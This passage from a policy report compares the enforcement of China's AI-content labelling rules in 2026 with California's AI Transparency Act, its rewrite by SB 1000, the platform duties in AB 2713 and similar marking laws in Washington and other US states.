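*China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes an action in February 2026 as the first major enforcement disclosed since labelling became mandatory. There seems to be no comparable total for 2025. In December that year, Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025) reported that regulators had closed a batch of accounts, but that campaign targeted false market information and illegal stock promotion.

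The 2026 figures below all come from the CAC. TechNode (2026) reported the February figures, and the CAC's own notice, 中央网信办 (2026), gives the July figures. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) cover the two phases of a wider campaign against AI misuse. The November figures come from 中央网信办's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026).

| Action in 2026 | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
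|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled AI content (February) | Over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| Short videos that broke the tagging rules (July) | Over 241,000 | Over 21,000 |
| AI misuse, first phase (from April) | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| AI misuse, second phase (to September) | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |
| AI impersonation of public figures (November) | Over 47,000 | 3,961 |

Only the February action was mainly about missing AI labels, and it also covered fabricated stories and impersonation. The July action covered all six tags. Its published examples are mostly staged scenes, such as a supposed single father delivering food with his child. Platforms corrected or added tags about 1.275 million times. The two phases of the misuse campaign also targeted violent, vulgar and false material that would have been illegal even with a label.

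Yu reports much larger numbers for labelling itself. By about the end of 2025, major AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items, and major platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. Most chatbot answers never reach a social platform, so the gap between the two figures does not measure evasion. Judging compliance would require knowing how much AI content people posted in total, which nobody appears to have measured on a large scale. In September, a reporter's spot check of short online dramas found labels on most but not all of the AI-made ones (新浪财经, *记者调查：部分AI微短剧仍未标注AI*, 2026).

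### Fraud, false accusations and control of speech

The harms officials cite to justify labelling are real. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes two men who used AI to make fake videos of car crashes, one of which also showed the head of a company. The November campaign dealt with accounts that cloned celebrities' faces and voices to sell goods. Labels can help people recognise such fakes if the person posting hasn't removed them. In a survey one month after the rules took effect, 60% of respondents said labels helped them identify AI content. However, the survey came from the secretariat of the committee that wrote the technical guidance, and it recorded opinions rather than how well people identified AI content.

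Some viewers do not realise that labelled content is AI-generated. 工人日报's *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (2026) discusses why labels still fail to stop deception, and describes AI-made boys who wept on camera about their poverty. Older viewers bought goods to help them, and some took a train to visit one of the boys.

Labels also do little against false claims that genuine content is AI-generated. In another police case that Xinhua describes, a man made such a claim about a company's driving video, and the absence of a label could not settle whether the video was genuine.

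Although the Measures do not require platforms to detect AI-generated content, enforcement pushes them to do so. In February the CAC ordered platforms to step up inspections, and by September it was praising them for stronger detection systems and larger databases of faces and voices. Detection adds to platforms' costs and puts users at risk of being falsely accused of posting unlabelled AI content. According to 上游新闻's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026), platforms may limit the reach of such content, remove it or restrict the account.

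One such case reached the Beijing Internet Court. 费 (2026), in *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章*, reports that a platform's algorithm classified a user's own writing as unlabelled AI text. The platform hid the text, suspended the user's right to post and rejected an appeal. In court it argued that its algorithm was a trade secret. The judges held that a platform may police AI content but needs a reasonable basis, and that expecting drafts of something written on the spot was unrealistic. They ordered the platform to restore the text and delete the violation from its records. The ruling gives wrongly accused users a useful argument, but they may have to sue to benefit from it. Article 6 of the Measures calls for a notice when content is only suspected to be AI-generated, which would have done this user far less harm.

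The more serious worry is state control. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require providers to verify users' real identities, keep logs, review both prompts and outputs, and report illegal or "negative" information to the authorities. Although the labels themselves do not identify users, investigators could use the reference number in a file's metadata to trace an anonymous post to the provider's logs, and from there to a named person. The EU Guidelines, by contrast, rule out using information about the creator for marking.

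The Provisions also require services to follow the "correct political direction" and ban content that harms the nation's image. The authorities have used their powers against much more than fraud. The notice for the second phase of the misuse campaign, 中央网信办 (2026), lists accounts penalised for AI videos that gave characters from *Journey to the West* and other classic novels new personalities and lurid plots. According to an automated summary in OECD's *China Cracks Down on AI-Generated Military Misinformation* (2026), the authorities also closed accounts over AI stories about the military that they considered false or defamatory. A correct label would not have protected either group, because the authorities objected to the content, and it would have made their posts easier to find.

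## California's AI Transparency Act and laws in other US states

California requires hidden marks on AI-generated images, video and audio but not on text, so its law does not bear on the dispute over watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT. Like China, the state also imposes duties on the platforms where people see the content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) describes a three-step plan to label all AI content as fake, label much genuine content as real, and display those labels prominently online. Only the first step is in force so far. The platform duties start on 1 January 2027, and those for camera makers start a year later.

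### The 2024 law and its first amendment

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 942, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), in September 2024. As first written, it applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than one million monthly visitors or users.

These providers had to put a hidden mark, which the Act calls a latent disclosure, in the images, video and audio their systems created. The mark had to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. Providers also had to give users the option of adding a visible label, and to run a free public tool for detecting content their systems had created.

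A provider that licensed its system to another company had to make the licensee keep the marking function. If the provider learned that the licensee had disabled marking, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence.

The penalty remains $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, far below the EU's maximum. The Act doesn't specify whether each unmarked image is its own violation, and the total could be much higher if a court decided that it was. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for these penalties. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private individuals cannot.

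A second law, AB 853, moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties that take effect later for platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and recorders. According to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026), the delay gave companies more time and matched the EU's start date. In a California State Senate press release, the chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules called the two regimes "aligned". That is fair for hidden marks on images, but the EU rules also cover text and require visible labels on deepfakes.

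### The rewrite of September 2026

The original version lasted about two months, until Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September. The new law took effect the same day. The table compares the earlier rules with the enacted text of SB 1000, which CalMatters reproduces.

| | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Any size, if publicly accessible in California |
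| Visible label | Provider must offer it as an option | No requirement |
| Hidden mark | On images, video and audio the system creates | Also on content it alters, except by minor modification |
| Information in the mark | Provider, system, version, time, date, identifier | The same, plus whether the system created or altered the content |
| Checking tool | Provider's own free detector | Free "disclosure verification tool", which a third party may run |
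| Licensee disables marking | Provider revokes the licence within 96 hours | Provider ends access or sends a notice within 72 hours |
| Exempt media, if not user-generated | Video games, television, streaming, films, interactive experiences | Video games |

SB 1000's removal of the user threshold affects more companies than its other changes. The law gives newly covered companies no grace period, so a two-person start-up with a public image generator immediately went from no duties to the full set. It can, however, send users to another company's verification tool if that tool can read the start-up's marks and is easy to find from the start-up's interface. Larger providers had to adjust too. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) warns that many companies will have to revisit compliance measures they recently put in place.

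The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and compatible with widely recognised industry standards. Neither C2PA metadata nor a company's own watermark meets both requirements well. A watermark that points to a signed record comes closest, and the Act seems to allow this because the mark can provide its information through a link.

Like the EU, California requires all this only as far as it is technically feasible. SB 942 had required providers to include information only where doing so was "feasible and reasonable". SB 1000 drops "and reasonable", which probably makes it harder for providers to argue that complying would cost too much.

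Marking altered content covers the many convincing fakes that start as genuine photographs. It also helps with a trick that the Assembly committee describes, in which someone runs a real image through an AI system so that it gets a mark and looks fake. An "altered" mark is less misleading here than a "created" mark, though it would still cast doubt on a picture that had barely changed. The exception for minor modifications includes resizing, cropping, and changes to brightness or colour. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, criticised this exception. Cropping does seem a questionable inclusion, since it can remove the part of a picture that explains the rest.

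CITED also objected to the loss of the visible label, which it called the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything without one is authentic. TechNet, a technology industry group, considered the labels unfeasible. Removing the label takes away little protection, since it was optional and anyone who wanted to deceive would have left it off. But viewers now have to rely on platforms to tell them what the hidden mark contains, or check the file themselves.

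### Licensees, open models and assistive technology

If a start-up licenses an image generator and removes its marking code, the provider has 72 hours after finding out to end the start-up's access or send it a notice. After a notice, the start-up has 96 hours to restore marking or stop using the system, and to report which it did. If the start-up does neither or fails to report, the provider must tell the Attorney General.

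TechNet had complained that an earlier draft made model developers police their customers. The final text addresses much of this complaint. Providers don't have to monitor licensees, and they must act only when they know that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download will therefore have few obligations when anonymous users remove the marking.

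AB 853 also regulates open models through the sites that distribute them. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers AI models for download must not knowingly provide a system that doesn't add the required marks to its output. Because the user threshold is gone, this rule should apply to small projects as well as popular ones. It can keep unmarked versions off well-known sites, but it can't stop someone from removing the marking code after downloading a compliant version.

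SB 1000 also exempts assistive technology until 2029. Disability Rights California pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices in place of natural speech. A mark would present their own words as synthetic and might reveal their disability. Providers that falsely claim the exemption face a penalty of $50,000 per violation, again counted daily. When the exemption ends, every provider's mark will have to indicate whether the system is mainly assistive technology. This will make it clearer why a voice is synthetic, but also make the mark more likely to reveal the speaker's disability.

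### Whether providers had working detectors

Many large providers weren't ready in August. Indicator and the digital rights group WITNESS ran 243 tests for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, covering tools from thirteen companies that all exceeded California's user threshold, according to traffic estimates. Seven of the companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

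This is a poor result, because recognising one's own mark is much easier than recognising AI content in general. Piedmont Exedra reported that Google and Meta did not respond when a reporter asked on 3 August whether they were complying.

SB 1000 may have made some of the seven compliant without new engineering, if a suitable third-party tool can read their marks. It also ends any lawsuit filed under the earlier version over conduct that the new version allows. The legal position is less clear for tools that miss their own company's images, because the Act requires a tool to let users "assess" whether content came from the provider's system but sets no minimum detection rate.

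California still protects public access to detection tools better than the EU protects access to text detectors. A California provider may place only reasonable limits on its tool, to protect its system or prevent malicious use. The tool must accept uploads and web addresses, and other software must be able to call it, so a newsroom could build one page that queries many providers' tools at once.

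### What platforms must keep and show

A hidden mark doesn't help most viewers unless the platform preserves it and displays the information it contains. Platforms often strip metadata when they process an upload, and few people would open a file to look for it.

AB 853 set out rules for platforms, but California replaced them before they could start. The new version is in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a law that Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1000. It covers social media, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million unique monthly users. From 1 January 2027, these platforms must:

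- detect provenance data in or associated with the content they distribute;
- show clearly whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a camera or recorder, and name the system or device;
- let users inspect the data;
- avoid knowingly stripping the data or its digital signature, as far as is technically feasible.

The last duty now covers downloads as well as uploads, so the record should stay with a file that someone saves and reposts elsewhere. Under AB 853, one option for letting users inspect the data was to let them download the content with its data attached. AB 2713 lets platforms offer the data alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. This format guards against the forgery that China's unsigned records make possible.

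If someone posts an AI picture of a flooded town square with its C2PA record intact, the platform will have to say that AI made it and name the system. A screenshot of the picture won't contain that record. Unlike China, California doesn't require platforms to ask users whether a post is AI-generated or to warn viewers when they suspect it is.

A watermark might survive a screenshot, but platforms have to act only on data that works with widely adopted standards. They can ignore a watermark that only its maker can read, even though it may be the only mark left. However, AB 2713 refers to data "otherwise associated with" content, which could include a signed record that a watermark points to. If courts or regulators read it that way, platforms would have to look up such records, and the law would apply to many more reposted images. Otherwise, it will mostly apply to images posted by people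 who haven't tried to hide that the images were AI-generated.

The duty on camera makers is meant to help identify genuine recordings rather than AI-generated ones. Devices must by default embed the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The rule applies only to devices first produced for sale from 1 January 2028, and only as far as feasible under existing standards. Older phones and cameras will stay in use for years, so a missing camera record will be weak evidence that a picture is fake.

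### Marking laws in other states

Few states have comparable laws. Pluribus News (2026) reported around mid-year that Connecticut, Utah and Washington had followed California, and that a similar bill passed by New York's legislature was awaiting signature. Utah's law, the Digital Content Provenance Standards, dates from March 2026. According to the summary in LexBlog's *California AI Transparency Act* collection, businesses in Utah and Washington may have to include provenance data in content that people create or alter with generative AI.

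Washington's law is the closest to the original version of California's. *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) passed the House by 55 votes to 38 and the Senate by 46 to 3, and Governor Bob Ferguson approved it on 24 March. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers systems with over one million monthly users that consumers in Washington can access for personal use. Providers must include provenance data in images, video and audio that their systems create or materially alter.

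Washington's marking requirement is looser than California's. It applies only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable", according to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026), so a company can cite cost as well as technical difficulty. Either a watermark or data embedded in the file could meet the requirement. The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report* shows that a committee cut the bill's requirements for a provenance detection tool. Providers must still let users check whether content came from their systems, according to Summit Law Group's *What Lawyers and AI Companies Need to Know About Washington's HB 1170*.

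Published accounts differ on when the law takes effect. Gonzalez, writing in the trade publication Compliance Week, expects January 2027, while Ungovr's *Washington*, an unofficial tracker, lists 1 January 2028. Companies should check the statute before relying on the later date.

Several other kinds of state law also mention AI disclosure, which makes the number of marking laws look larger than it is:

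| Type of law | Example | Who must disclose what |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | California's AI Transparency Act | AI providers mark all images, video and audio from their systems |
| Elections | California's AB 2355 | Campaign material must disclose AI alterations |
| Chatbots | Washington's HB 2225 | Companion chatbots must tell users they are not human |
| Advertising | California's SB 1050 | Advertisements must disclose prominent AI-made performers |

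SB 1050 applies only to performers whom viewers could not recognise as a real person. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares it with an earlier New York law, which excludes audio-only advertisements. Both laws govern what an advertiser tells its audience, so an advertisement could need a notice under SB 1050 even if the AI provider had already placed a hidden mark in the video.

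### Free speech and federal pre-emption

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies say things. Courts have generally been more willing to uphold laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products than laws that make them express a view, but they can still strike down a factual disclosure requirement if it is too burdensome.

Courts have blocked two of California's 2024 laws on election deepfakes, according to the Assembly committee. One required platforms to remove or label the deepfakes, and the other banned distributing certain deceptive material. The advertising industry opposed SB 1050 on free-speech grounds, saying it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

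The AI Transparency Act looks easier to defend than the election laws. It bans no content, applies regardless of the message, and requires disclosure of facts such as the system's name and the date. SB 1000 also removed the visible label, the requirement that came closest to putting words on a user's picture. But dropping the user threshold creates a new difficulty because the Act now covers hobbyists who release free models, and the case for treating their work as ordinary commercial activity is weaker. Platforms could separately object to displaying information about other people's posts. If a court struck down one duty in AB 853, a severability clause would preserve the rest.

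California argues that people need to know where content comes from. In SB 1000, the legislature cites fraud, extortion, election integrity and public health as reasons for the Act. The state has made a similar argument against Elon Musk's company xAI in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in a case about a different California law that requires AI companies to disclose what they used to train their models. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a lower court refused to block that law and that the state told the appeals court it served "an important governmental interest" in transparency. A ruling on compelled disclosure could influence a challenge to the marking rules, although a list of training data may expose trade secrets, while a mark's date and system name do not.

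The other threat is pre-emption, under which a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In 2025 Congress considered making some federal funds conditional on states agreeing not to regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99–0 that July to drop the idea (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for State AI Regulation*). The White House still prefers lighter regulation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in late September, while Newsom was deciding which bills to sign, and endorsed a federal policy that favours self-regulation. Companies can't use that endorsement as a defence in California, because a voluntary federal policy does not displace a state statute.
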